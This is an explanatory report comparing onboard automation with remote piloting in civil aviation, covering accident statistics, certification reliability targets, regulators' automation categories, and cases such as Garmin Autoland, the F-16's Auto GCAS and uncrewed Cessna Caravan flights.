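# Onboard Autonomy or Remote Piloting: Two Routes to Safer Civil Aviation

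## How airliners are flown today, and what the alternatives are called

Civil aviation covers all flying outside the armed forces, from scheduled airliners to two-seat training aircraft and delivery drones. Two pilots fly nearly every airliner, using equipment that already does much of the steering. Accidents have become rare, and crews' mistakes contribute to many of those that remain. People who want to prevent those accidents have two broad options. They can automate jobs aboard the aircraft one at a time (holding altitude, avoiding traffic, landing), with someone other than the manufacturer checking each job before the next is automated. Or they can move the pilot to a ground station, connected to the aircraft by a radio or satellite link called the command link. A third position is to keep two pilots in the cockpit. Real designs often mix these ideas, and regulators, lawyers and sales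 departments use the word "autonomous" to mean different things.

### Two pilots and an autopilot

On each flight, one of the two pilots is the "pilot flying" and the other is the "pilot monitoring". The captain, who has legal command, and the first officer usually swap these roles from one flight to the next. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, either by hand or by setting the autopilot. The pilot monitoring talks to air traffic control, reads the checklists, moves the flaps and landing gear on request, and watches both the instruments and the other pilot. Much of the value of having two pilots comes from this monitoring, because each can catch the other's mistakes. Either can also land alone if the other falls ill.

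Before departure the crew enter the route into a flight management computer, one typing and the other checking. They taxi and take off by hand, although an autothrottle usually holds the engine thrust during the take-off run. The pilot monitoring calls out the speeds, and the captain typically decides whether to abandon the take-off. Some minutes after take-off, the pilot flying engages the autopilot, which steers along the stored route and holds altitude while the autothrottle holds speed. From then on the crew mostly give the automation instructions and check the results. If a controller clears them to a new altitude, one pilot dials it in, the other confirms the number, and both watch the aircraft level off.

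On most flights, the pilot at the controls disconnects the autopilot during the final approach and lands by hand. In fog, the autopilot can land the aircraft and keep it on the runway centreline after touchdown, provided the aircraft and runway are suitably equipped and the crew is trained. The pilots monitor the landing throughout and are ready to abandon it.

In normal flight, computers also meter fuel to the engines and regulate cabin pressure without the crew's attention. A collision-avoidance system exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and alerts the crew to climb or descend if one comes too close, and another system warns of rising ground. On an ordinary airliner, pilots still taxi the aircraft, negotiate with controllers, judge whether a gap between storms is wide enough to fly through, and work out what has failed when the symptoms match no checklist.

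The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) credits automation with reducing losses of control, mid-air collisions and crashes into terrain. Its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) also lists drawbacks: confusing combinations of modes, over-reliance on automation, and too little practice for pilots at the tasks the equipment normally does. The agency notes that pilots add resilience because they handle situations that neither the designer nor the airline anticipated.

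### How often flights end in accidents

According to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, scheduled airlines made about 38 million flights in 2025 and had 85 accidents. That is 2.2 accidents per million departures, down from 2.6 in 2024. Four of the accidents were fatal, or 0.11 per million departures. But deaths rose from 296 to 387, because an Air India Boeing 787 lost power and crashed after take-off from Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing 260 people. Investigators had not finished their work on that crash when the Flight Safety Foundation reported on ICAO's figures.

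The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, reported different totals for the same year, with 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, and a rate of 1.32 accidents per million flights. IATA (2026) leaves out non-fatal events unless the damage is major and exceeds $1 million or a tenth of the aircraft's insured value, which lowers its total. It also includes commercial flights outside the published schedules, which probably accounts for some of the extra fatal accidents. Fatal accidents are so few that IATA's five-year average is a more reliable guide than any single year's rate. That average was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

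ICAO concentrates on five types of accident that have historically killed the most people:

- controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew unintentionally fly a working aircraft into ground, water or an obstacle
- loss of control in flight
- mid-air collision
- runway excursion, in which an aircraft runs off the end or side of a runway
- runway incursion, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway in use

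The most frequent accidents are much less dramatic. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) lists nine tail strikes (the tail scrapes the runway), seven landing gear events, seven runway excursions and six cases of ground damage. These 29 of the 51 accidents happened on or near the ground, where the least is automated.

Most deaths happen in other kinds of accident. Of the 394 people who died on board in 2025, 64 were in a collision between a regional jet and a helicopter at Washington and 48 in a single flight into terrain. Another 279 died in accidents, including the Air India crash, that IATA classifies as "other end state". That label covers accidents that fit no standard category or for which investigators have not yet published enough to classify them. Its use may be why IATA recorded no loss-of-control accidents in 2025, while ICAO names loss of control as the category most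 in need of attention.

Small aircraft have a far worse record. US statistics count them under general aviation, which covers all civil flying except airline, commuter and on-demand charter operations. Most of these aircraft fly with one pilot, though the category also includes business jets with two. The FAA Safety Briefing (2026) gives a preliminary rate of 0.61 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours for fiscal year 2025, the lowest up to then. GAJSC (2026), the industry and government committee that tracks the rate, estimated 0.52 for fiscal year 2026 up to 24 August. Its working groups have worked on loss of control, engine and other component failures, and flight into terrain.

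Airline accident rates are given per flight and general aviation rates per hour, so one must be converted to compare them. If an airline flight lasts about two hours, IATA's five-year average comes to one fatal accident in roughly 11 million hours. The fiscal 2025 rate for US general aviation comes to one in about 164,000 hours, which is nearly 70 times higher. This gap does not measure the value of a second pilot, because light aircraft often have a single engine and little backup equipment, and their pilots usually have much less training and recent practice and no airline dispatcher or maintenance department to support them.

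### What "pilot error" means in a count

Accident statistics classify what happened separately from why it happened. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) assigns each accident a "defining event", the one event in the sequence that determines the accident's category, according to the glossary to the NTSB's *Statistical Reviews* (2026). One such category is loss of control, which can result from ice on a wing, a failed instrument or a mishandled stall, so the category alone doesn't show whether the crew was at fault. The NTSB lists causal and contributing factors in its findings, which it added to its public accident dashboard only in May 2026 (NTSB, 2026).

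"Pilot error" means that something the crew did, or failed to do, contributed to the accident. *Additional FAA Efforts Could Mitigate Safety Risks* (2012), a Claims Journal news item on a federal audit, attributes most general aviation accidents to pilot error. Such statements are usually fair but incomplete, because accidents often have other contributing causes. If a crew land too far down a wet runway and the aircraft runs off the end into a concrete structure, the crew made a mistake, but so did whoever allowed the concrete to be there. IATA counts airport facilities as a contributor to 16% of the accidents in 2025, and its director general, Willie Walsh, said that rigid obstacles near runways had probably made some survivable accidents fatal.

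The share of accidents attributed to pilot error therefore does not show how many accidents removing the pilot would prevent. It leaves out flights on which the crew dealt with a failure and landed without an accident, and it does not account for new accidents that the replacement might cause. The data are also incomplete. IATA found published final reports for only 127 of the 203 accidents in 2019–2023 (63%), and for only 19% of the accidents in Africa. Worldwide percentages for causes therefore depend more heavily on the countries that finish their investigations.

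### How reliable the equipment must be

Regulators assess equipment by its predicted failures as well as its past ones. US and European certification rules for large aeroplanes require a manufacturer to list the ways its systems could fail, judge the effect of each failure on the aircraft and the people aboard, and show that failures with worse effects are less likely. The rules and their guidance sort these effects into five classes of severity.

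| Class of failure | Effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | About 1 in 10 million |
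| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure comes from a rough calculation. When regulators set it, experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of those due to failures of aircraft systems. New designs were to do no worse, so all systems together could cause at most one such accident in ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them. The target therefore applies to each catastrophic failure separately, and it covers only equipment. The actual fatal accident rate can be many times higher because crews, weather, maintenance and air traffic control also contribute to accidents. The rules also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable it is. Regulators accept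 higher failure rates for small aircraft, around one in a million flight hours for catastrophic failures in the simplest piston types.

The world's airlines take around 13 years to fly a billion hours, assuming about two hours a flight. Manufacturers cannot fly enough tests to measure whether they meet the target, so they must argue from analysis that they do.

The class of a failure depends partly on whether someone can notice and correct it. If an autopilot drifts off its altitude in cruise and two pilots correct it, the failure may be minor. If nobody can notice, the same drift could end in a collision, which makes the failure catastrophic. Based on the table, the equipment would then have to be up to a million times more reliable to do the same job. This is the main technical drawback of removing supervision, whether the pilot leaves the aircraft or merely stops watching.

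### Four categories for a task

The FAA based its 2025 framework on the same point. Its officials hold that designers automate particular tasks rather than whole aircraft, and that a phrase like "autonomous aircraft" is too broad for setting requirements. Even "navigating" may be too broad, and a designer may have to split it into smaller tasks before anyone can specify what the equipment and the pilot must each be able to do. The FAA also separates control tasks, such as those of an autopilot or autothrottle, from information tasks, such as calculating fuel or take-off performance.

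Each task's category depends on the answers to three questions. The examples in the table are from ordinary airliners and do not come from the FAA.

| Category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must a pilot supervise? | Can a pilot perform the task? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes | A flight director shows on a display the pitch and bank to fly, and the pilot moves the controls |
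| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes | The autopilot holds altitude while the pilots check that it does |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes | A controller regulates cabin pressure unattended, and the crew can switch to manual |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No | A digital engine control meters fuel, and the pilot sets the thrust but has no way to meter fuel by hand |

An airliner with two pilots can thus contain all four categories at once. What matters for safety is which tasks sit in which row.

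The step from alternative to autonomous automation is larger than the table suggests. Alternative automation may work only under certain conditions, such as particular weather or runways, which engineers call its operating domain. Outside them, the pilot performs the task. The FAA requires autonomous automation to identify and carry out an appropriate response in every possible operating condition, because nobody can step in. The agency adds that uncrewed flight depends on making some tasks autonomous. Moving the pilot to the ground therefore does not avoid the problem of onboard automation, since some tasks cannot wait for a pilot to respond over a radio link.

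The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a different scale, which applies only to systems based on artificial intelligence. EASA (2026) summarised its four levels in a paper for an Asia-Pacific regulators' conference in September. At level 0 the AI gathers and analyses information without feeding into decisions. At level 1 it supports a person's analysis or decision. At level 2 it makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight. Level 3, "advanced automation", covers operation with little or no human intervention in real time. In June 2026 EASA proposed guidance for level 3 that described operations in which the human user is either remotely present or not present.

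The two scales line up only roughly. EASA's level 2 resembles the FAA's supervised category, and its level 3 covers both the alternative and autonomous categories. The FAA's table also includes conventional autopilots, which need no EASA AI level because they work from fixed control laws. EASA has written guidance on "human-AI teaming", while the FAA asks designers to avoid the word "teaming" because it can mislead pilots about what a tool can do.

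### The legal line between remotely piloted and autonomous

Neither scale settles who is legally in charge of a flight. In Britain that question went to the Law Commission of England and Wales, the statutory body that recommends law reforms to the government, which published its final report, *Aviation Autonomy*, on 20 May 2026. UK regulations already defined an autonomous operation as one in which an uncrewed aircraft flies without a remote pilot being able to intervene, but there was no legal definition of "highly automated", as the Law Commission (2024) pointed out in its first consultation. The summary of *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) recommends keeping the existing distinction between remotely piloted and autonomous flight. If a responsible person off the aircraft can intervene in the flight, that person is a remote pilot and the flight is remotely piloted, and if nobody can, it is autonomous.

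The commissioners accept that this makes it hard for a flight to count as autonomous and easy for it to count as remotely piloted. Someone who watches an automatic flight on a screen and could change its course is a remote pilot, even if that person never touches a control. The commissioners want a clear distinction because it determines who has which duties. They would give the remote pilot of a commercial flight the responsibilities of an airliner's commander, while in autonomous operations responsibility would shift towards the operator.

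Some companies had envisioned a new role, the "flight supervisor", who would oversee several automatic aircraft at once. The commissioners declined to create it because they found it hard to distinguish from the existing remote pilot role, which they thought sufficient, and too new to define for every use. Keeping the remote pilot role also fits the Chicago Convention, the treaty that underlies international aviation law.

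Wisk Aero, a Californian company owned by Boeing, describes its four-passenger electric air taxi as autonomous and self-flying. The aircraft has no pilot aboard, and onboard computers fly the route while a "multi-vehicle supervisor" on the ground oversees flights and can step in. Under the British definition, however, that supervisor is a remote pilot and every such flight is remotely piloted, because the supervisor can change the aircraft's course even though computers fly it from minute to minute.

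The FAA's terms give a third description, which classifies each task separately. If the supervisor can order a diversion but cannot move the control surfaces, keeping the aircraft stable would be an autonomous task. Choosing where to land would be supervised or alternative, depending on whether the supervisor has to watch.

British rules do not deal with flights that switch between remotely piloted and autonomous phases, and the commissioners found too little information to recommend a general change. If the government does allow switching, the commissioners want the rules to state who is responsible before, during and after the switch. A failed command link can cause much the same change without anyone deciding to make it, because the aircraft flies on with nobody able to intervene until the link returns.

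## The case for automating one flight function at a time

When the command link to an uncrewed aircraft fails, only the equipment aboard can keep flying it. People who favour automating one flight function at a time therefore argue that engineers should improve that equipment first, while pilots stay in the cockpit. Some results of this approach are already in service. Garmin, an American avionics maker, sells a system that lands a light aircraft after its pilot passes out, and US Air Force fighters carry one that pulls them out of dives.

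### The argument and its disputed premises

Garmin's Phil Straub told NBAA (2021), the US business aviation association, that pilots are prone to distraction, fixation and overload, and that training reduces these weaknesses only so far. Computers have limits too, he said, but a computer and a crew that work well together can each make up for the other's. These points are only part of the argument for automating in stages, and some of its premises are much more contested than others.

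1. Many fatal accidents happen to aircraft that still work, because the pilot has passed out, is overloaded or has misjudged the aircraft's position. Few people dispute this, though they disagree about how many such accidents automation would prevent.
2. For certain jobs, equipment aboard reacts faster than a pilot, never tires and needs no command link. This is widely accepted for narrow jobs and contested for broad ones, such as judging a line of storms.
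3. Engineers can define a job narrowly enough that the equipment seldom interferes when nobody needs it. This is contested, and the answer varies with the type of aircraft.
4. An auditor who did not build the equipment can learn enough from one function's design and service record to decide on the next. This is contested because emergencies are rare, so the record builds up slowly.
5. An aircraft with some jobs automated and the rest left to the pilot is safer than the aircraft it replaces. This is the most contested premise, because pilots may pay less attention, or lose skills, as the automation does more.

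If all five are true, each step saves lives by itself. A regulator who dislikes the results can stop there, and nobody has to decide in advance whether pilots will ever leave the cockpit.

The potential gain is largest in light aircraft. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2024), a study for the FAA, cites a review of US general aviation accident reports which found that various automatic safety systems might have prevented 71% of the accidents examined. A system that steers the aircraft away from the ground looked the most promising and could prevent up to 26% of fatal accidents, or about 110 deaths a year. These figures are best read as upper limits, since few light aircraft carry such equipment and it would not work every time.

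### Garmin Autoland, from trigger to shutdown

Garmin introduced Autoland in 2019, and the FAA approved it in 2020 for three single-engine aircraft: the Piper M600, the Daher TBM 940 and the Cirrus Vision Jet. More than 1,700 aircraft now carry it, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*.

The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice for other pilots, describes three ways Autoland can start. A pilot or passenger can press a button. If the aircraft is flying erratically, the system steadies it, checks whether the pilot responds and takes over if not. If the cabin loses pressure, which can make a pilot without supplemental oxygen lose consciousness within minutes, a related function, emergency descent mode, takes the aircraft down to thicker air, and Autoland then makes the same check.

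Next the system picks an airport. According to Franklin's *Emergency Autoland* (2021), an article for EASA, it considers suitable airports within 200 nautical miles (370 km) and the destination in the flight plan. The airport must have a published approach that uses satellite navigation. The software weighs runway length and width, distance, fuel, terrain and weather, and it favors airports with a control tower. Garmin's engineers began by asking how pilots choose an airport, according to Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot*. The software avoids the busiest class of US airport and normally chooses a smaller one nearby. If rain or snow at the chosen airport becomes too heavy, it selects another. If it finds no airport within reach, such as over an ocean, it flies straight and level and keeps searching.

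Autoland can transmit to air traffic controllers but can't act on their replies. It sets the transponder, the device that identifies the aircraft on radar, to the emergency code and broadcasts a mayday on the frequency the pilot last used. After waiting 25 seconds so that controllers can move conflicting traffic, it announces "pilot incapacitation", the aircraft's position, the chosen runway and the minutes left to landing. It repeats this message on the emergency frequency that other aircraft monitor and, within 12 nautical miles, on the airport's own frequency. Passengers in the front seats can talk to controllers through a headset and see the route on the cockpit screens.

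The aircraft then flies to the start of the approach and circles there if it needs to lose height. Autoland lowers the flaps and landing gear, adjusts the thrust, raises the nose just before touchdown, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. It doesn't taxi off the runway, and it keeps broadcasting that a disabled aircraft is there.

Autoland has many limitations. The FAA warns that it does not look for other aircraft and is not connected to the collision-avoidance system. It has no information about closed runways, poor braking conditions or vehicles on the runway, and it may land against the flow of traffic. If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight ahead until the signal returns. Franklin adds that it may not work after a mechanical failure or when fuel runs out, and that a passenger's foot on a rudder pedal can interfere with it.

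Controllers and other pilots make up for several of these gaps by clearing the way. Regulators can accept such a limited system because the alternative is an aircraft that nobody on board can fly, and because a pilot who recovers can switch it off. Autoland is not approved for everyday landings. Its makers would need a much stronger safety case to get that approval, because the system would be compared with an alert pilot.

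### The first emergency use

On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop built in 1984, left Aspen, Colorado, according to Daleo in *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*. It carried two pilots and no passengers, and the cabin suddenly lost pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet. According to a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, the pilots put on their oxygen masks immediately, and emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically. Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

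Both pilots were conscious throughout and chose to leave Autoland on. The operator's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said they did so because the aircraft was in cloud over mountains with ice building up, and they did not know why it had lost pressure. He also said the emergency systems were "binary (all-or-nothing)", so the pilots could not keep some of the automation and switch off the rest. They monitored the flight, tried to communicate as far as the system allowed and stayed ready to take over.

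Meanwhile, an automated voice on the tower frequency was reporting "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. Ryan Barstad, a pilot flying nearby, heard someone on the emergency frequency report the loss of pressure, apparently through an oxygen mask. After a couple of calls, Barstad heard nothing more from him. The tower controller told another pilot that the King Air had no radio, held other traffic, and cleared the King Air to land on any runway in case its crew could hear. The King Air landed and stopped on the runway, and neither pilot was hurt. Townsley later said that the reports of incapacitation were wrong and came only from the system's automatic messages. He did not explain why Autoland had engaged with two responsive pilots aboard, although the FAA's notice on the earlier installations describes the system checking for a response first. The crew may have missed the check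 while dealing with their masks, or the King Air's version may work differently.

Garmin called this the first use of Autoland from start to finish in a real emergency. It shows that the whole sequence can work outside a test, in bad weather and in an old, retrofitted airframe. But one success is little evidence of how often the sequence will work. At the usual 95% confidence level, it rules out only success rates below 5%, and ruling out rates below 95% would take 59 successes in a row. This crew could probably have landed without Autoland, so the system has yet to rescue an aircraft whose pilot could not fly.

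The event also exposed a weakness. The software could broadcast only one explanation, which was false, so for about 20 minutes controllers misunderstood what was happening aboard. The error did no harm that day, but a crew that needed help with a second problem, such as a fire, might have struggled to get it.

Auditors can learn much faster about needless activations, because these can happen on any ordinary flight. If the 1,700 aircraft each fly 200 hours a year, they log 340,000 hours in total, so a needless activation every 100,000 hours would turn up three or four times a year. Somebody would have to collect the records, though, including those of activations that a pilot cancelled within seconds. Garmin's phrase "from start-to-finish" does not rule out that some of these cancelled activations have occurred.

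### Pulling up before the ground

Automatic ground-collision avoidance has a longer record. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The company developed the Auto GCAS system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). A computer takes the jet's position from satellite navigation, predicts its path and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When only about 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control to the pilot.

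*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, reports that test pilots helped to choose the 1.5 seconds by flying at terrain and rating their anxiety. The study covered 15 test pilots, and those interviewed said that the system did not act sooner than they would have. The late timing reflects the designers' priorities, which Shapiro's Air Force magazine article *Point of Recovery* lists in order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a pilot who expects the system to take the controls during low flying will want it switched off, which would remove its protection.

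Shapiro describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds. The instructor, watching from another cockpit, expected it to hit the ground within four seconds, but the system rolled the jet upright and put it into a climb. By mid-2016 the system had saved four pilots, including the student. AFRL counted 11 by July 2020, and Lockheed Martin credits it, on an undated page, with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in 2014.

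Earlier flight tests included 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If those tests resembled real emergencies, they rule out a failure rate above about one in 550, which is far stronger evidence than a single landing can give. But Lockheed Martin and AFRL do not report how many needless pull-ups occurred in service, and an auditor would need both numbers.

Pilots can override the fielded system, but the designers had to decide how much authority to leave them. An early test version let the pilot override it fully at any time. NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, quotes Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, as saying that when a pilot pushed the wrong way, an override lasting 0.3 seconds used up hundreds of feet of extra height. Giving the pilot full authority over a manoeuvre this late can therefore put the pilot's life at risk.

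The system's history also shows a risk of the staged approach, which is that an audit based on bad data can delay a good system for years while pilots die. The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force stopped the programme. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis behind the decision lacked flying hours, which are needed to calculate accident rates. Mapes added them and made the case again, and F-16 squadrons received the system in 2014. Koltai and colleagues heard the saying that such accidents weed out the weak, and report that some decision makers still thought that good pilots don't crash.

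Other aircraft are harder to protect in this way. An aircraft pulling out of a dive loses roughly V²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1)) in height, where V is its speed, γ the dive angle, g the acceleration due to gravity and n the strength of the pull in multiples of gravity. At 150 metres per second in a 20-degree dive, a 5 g pull-up uses about 35 metres. A 2 g pull-up, which is more plausible for an airliner, uses about 140. An aircraft with a gentler pull-up has to begin its recovery earlier, when the pilot may still be in control, so false alarms become more likely.

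Hook and colleagues measured the trade-off between preventing crashes and taking over unnecessarily in a NASA ground-collision system adapted for light aircraft. The system prevented the aircraft from hitting the ground in 98.45% of more than 60,000 simulated emergencies. Many of the failures occurred near stalling speed in steep mountains. The researchers then ran the system on recordings of over 8,000 real Cessna 172 flights around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles. It would have taken over unnecessarily at least once on 34.05% of the flights. Most of these activations would have occurred near airports, often during landing practice, because a normal landing also brings an aircraft close to the ground.

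The recordings covered a little over 3,000 hours of flying. At the overall rate for US general aviation, that much flying would include about 0.02 fatal accidents, while some 2,700 flights had needless interventions. Some of the false activations came from errors in the recorded altitudes, so the true figure may be lower, but it would have to fall enormously to approach the expected number of fatal accidents. The researchers recommend further tuning before anyone relies on this version. A rule that lets a fighter ignore the ground until the last second or so cannot protect a training aircraft that lands every ten minutes.

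### Automatic manoeuvres in airliners

Some onboard automation needs a radio. AFRL flight-tested a system in 2017 that prevents both mid-air and ground collisions, but the Air Force could not put it into service because its fighters lacked a suitable encrypted data link for exchanging positions. The collision-avoidance system in airliners also relies on radio, but only between aircraft, so a failed command link would not disable it.

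When two airliners come too close, their collision-avoidance systems coordinate instructions so that one climbs and the other descends. On most types the pilot then disconnects the autopilot and follows the instruction by hand. On some Airbus types, beginning with the A380 in 2009, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre while the pilots watch. In 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing 71 people, after the Russian crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of their own system's instruction to climb. When the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, the system's instruction becomes the default, although the crew can still disconnect it. The system stops giving these instructions close to the ground, so it could not have directed the regional jet that collided with a helicopter at Washington in January 2025.

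Airbus has also tested automation for the parts of a flight that pilots still mostly fly by hand. Ordinary automatic landings follow radio beams from equipment beside the runway, but Airbus's Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project, which ended in June 2020, used cameras and image recognition aboard an A350-1000 airliner. The aircraft made eight automatic take-offs at Toulouse in December 2019, with two pilots and three test engineers aboard. Airbus flew more than 500 test flights. About 450 of them collected video for the software, and six, each with five take-offs and landings, tested the automation itself. Even 30 perfect landings would rule out only failure rates above about 10%, and certifying software that learns from video is also difficult.

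In 2023 Airbus began testing a system called DragonFly on the same type, again with test crews aboard. DragonFly can divert an airliner to a suitable airport and land it if the crew cannot, much as Autoland does for small aircraft.

### Whole flights in a Cessna Caravan

Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, wants to automate all the steering on a flight at once. Its first flight with nobody aboard was in September 2019, when a four-seat Cessna 172 took off south of San Jose and landed 15 minutes later (Kahn, 2020, *Cessna makes history by taking off and landing with no one aboard*). The company then moved to the Cessna 208 Caravan, a larger single-engine plane that airlines use to carry parcels to small airports.

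Reliable Robotics chose to seek approval for its Caravan system in stages. Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics’ Certification Plan Formally Approved By FAA* describes the plan, which the FAA accepted in 2023. The company is seeking a supplemental type certificate for an autopilot that stays engaged while the aircraft taxis, takes off, cruises and lands. In the first version, a licensed pilot in the cockpit programs the system but does not touch the flight controls. A later approval would add detect-and-avoid equipment and better behaviour after a lost link, and the pilot could then move to a control centre on the ground. Chief executive Robert Rose argued that much could improve in the meantime, because the system is meant to prevent loss of control, flight into terrain, fuel mismanagement and mid-air collisions.

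The order makes engineering sense because, with a pilot aboard, the company can find faults in the autopilot before anyone's safety depends on the command link. But a flight that ended well because the pilot stepped in is evidence against removing the pilot. An auditor reviewing the record from those years would therefore have to count every intervention and work out what would have happened without it.

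Reliable began test flights before receiving the certificates. On 21 November 2023 a modified Caravan with nobody aboard taxied, took off, flew a circuit and landed at Hollister, California, in about 12 minutes. Aviation Week reported that a remote pilot, Danah Tommalieh, supervised from 50 miles away, while observers on the ground watched the aircraft and four FAA inspectors were present. When the plan was approved, Rose had forecast that certification would take 18 to 24 months. In October 2026 the company was still flying demonstrations to supply data for certification, including one at Albuquerque as part of a federal pilot programme. *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a remote pilot controlled that Caravan, but that the FAA did not specify whether a safety pilot was aboard.

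Joby Aviation, better known for its electric air taxi, also has a converted Caravan, which it acquired along with the aircraft's control system when it bought another start-up, Xwing, in June 2024 (AIN, 2025). In September 2026 the company flew it across the United States. The aircraft left Concord, California, on 8 September and stopped at places including Phoenix, Fort Worth and an air force base in South Carolina before reaching the North Carolina coast (Browning, 2026, *Joby completes autonomous coast-to-coast US flight*). Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026) gives the distance as 3,199 miles. A safety pilot was aboard throughout and made no control inputs, while people on the ground supervised from up to 2,323 miles away.

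"Fully autonomous" is the company's description. In the FAA's terms, the automation was supervised, both by a safety pilot aboard and by people working remotely. The automation steered the aircraft, including during taxiing, take-offs and landings. The aircraft also rerouted around thunderstorms. The safety pilot recorded zero inputs, but that count would not include a new route sent by a remote supervisor. Joby had flown the aircraft around Hawaii in much the same way in the summer of 2025, with a safety pilot aboard and remote operators in Guam. The safety pilots made no manual inputs on those flights either, according to AFRL's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise*.

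The Hawaii exercise totaled 43.7 flight hours. Even light aircraft fly far longer than that between fatal accidents, so a few hundred uneventful hours cannot show that the system is safer than an ordinary pilot. The flights do show that it can handle unfamiliar airports and changing weather without constant intervention, which one could reasonably have doubted a few years earlier.

### Complacency, and how far design can answer it

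Critics of partial automation say that pilots who monitor a machine that almost never fails stop checking it, lose practice, and then have to take over at the worst moment. Designers can best avoid this by automating functions that nobody has to watch. With Auto GCAS, the F-16 pilot flies as before while the computer monitors the pilot, and computers are better suited to monitoring than people are. Autoland works the same way until it takes over. Neither system gives pilots much reason to practise less, though some may fly lower or fly alone when unwell because they expect the system to rescue them.

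The same principle extends to tasks that automation performs all the time, such as cabin pressure control, if the automation is reliable enough to need no supervision. If a task cannot be automated that reliably, designers can still make it obvious who is doing what. The King Air's all-or-nothing system left its crew little chance of mistaking who was flying, but it also took over radio calls that they could have made better themselves. Letting the pilots keep the radio would correct that fault but add another combination of settings for a crew to misread.

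Designers can also build systems that respond safely to an inattentive pilot, as Autoland does by checking whether the pilot responds. This check can detect a pilot who has stopped touching anything, but not one who presses the right button without thinking.

Reliable's first product is the hard case because its pilot will sit through entire flights without touching the controls but will still have to notice when the autopilot does something wrong. The evidence suggests that people do this kind of monitoring poorly. Better alarms can help the pilot notice a fault sooner, but landing by hand in a crosswind takes practice, which the pilot won't get on these flights because the autopilot does all the landings.

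## The case for moving the pilot to the ground

The pilot who will watch Reliable Robotics' autopilot from the cockpit, hands off the controls, could do the same job from a control room. People who favour remote piloting argue that the pilot would do it better there. They need a great deal of automation aboard the aircraft, but they want a trained person to stay responsible for every flight.

### Why a control room might beat a cockpit

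The argument starts from emergencies that no designer foresaw. Garmin's Autoland would land on a runway with a truck on it even if a controller radioed a warning, but a remote pilot who heard the warning could choose another airport. Such emergencies require making sense of an odd report and changing the plan, which a person with good enough information can do from anywhere.

A control room also makes it easier to keep pilots rested. On the longest flights, airlines carry extra pilots who sleep in bunks and take over partway, whereas a remote pilot can work an ordinary shift, brief a successor and go home. International rules already provide for such handovers. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Operation of Aircraft* (2025), a national rulebook that closely follows ICAO's text, requires each operator to have a procedure for one remote pilot to relieve another mid-flight. The pilot taking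 over must learn of any faults, nearby traffic, the current air traffic control clearance, the weather, the remaining fuel and the state of the command link. Night shifts tire people on the ground too, so the Fijian rules also call for limits on remote crews' duty hours.

If a remote pilot can't handle a problem alone, a second pilot or an engineer can walk over and look at the same screens. An airliner's crew can radio their company for advice, but they have to describe the fault while flying the aircraft.

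A pilot on the ground is safe from smoke, fumes and pressure loss in the cabin, and from attack by anyone aboard. In September 2010 a fire broke out in the cargo of a UPS Boeing 747 freighter that had just left Dubai. Smoke hid the instruments, the captain's oxygen supply failed, and the first officer could not see well enough to retune the radio. Both died when the aircraft crashed. A pilot on the ground could have read every instrument that still worked. The fire had also damaged the flight controls, so a remote pilot might have lost the aircraft anyway, but the crash would not have killed its crew. The simplest argument for piloting cargo aircraft remotely is that it would spare crews' lives even if the aircraft crashed just as often, though people under the flight path would still be at risk.

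A ground station can catch fire or lose power, and its pilot can have a heart attack. The Fijian rules require operators to plan for an incapacitated crew at the station. Unlike in a single-pilot aircraft, a replacement may be in the next room. Remote pilots also have less information than pilots aboard, who can feel vibration, smell burning and look out of the window. They know only what the sensors and the link deliver.

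Pilots on the ground still make mistakes, including some new kinds. In April 2006 a Predator B, an uncrewed US Customs and Border Protection patrol aircraft, crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The pilot's console had frozen, so the pilot switched control to the one beside it. The NTSB found that a lever on the second console was set to cut off fuel, which stopped the engine. Pilots in a cockpit cannot make this mistake because they have only one set of fuel controls.

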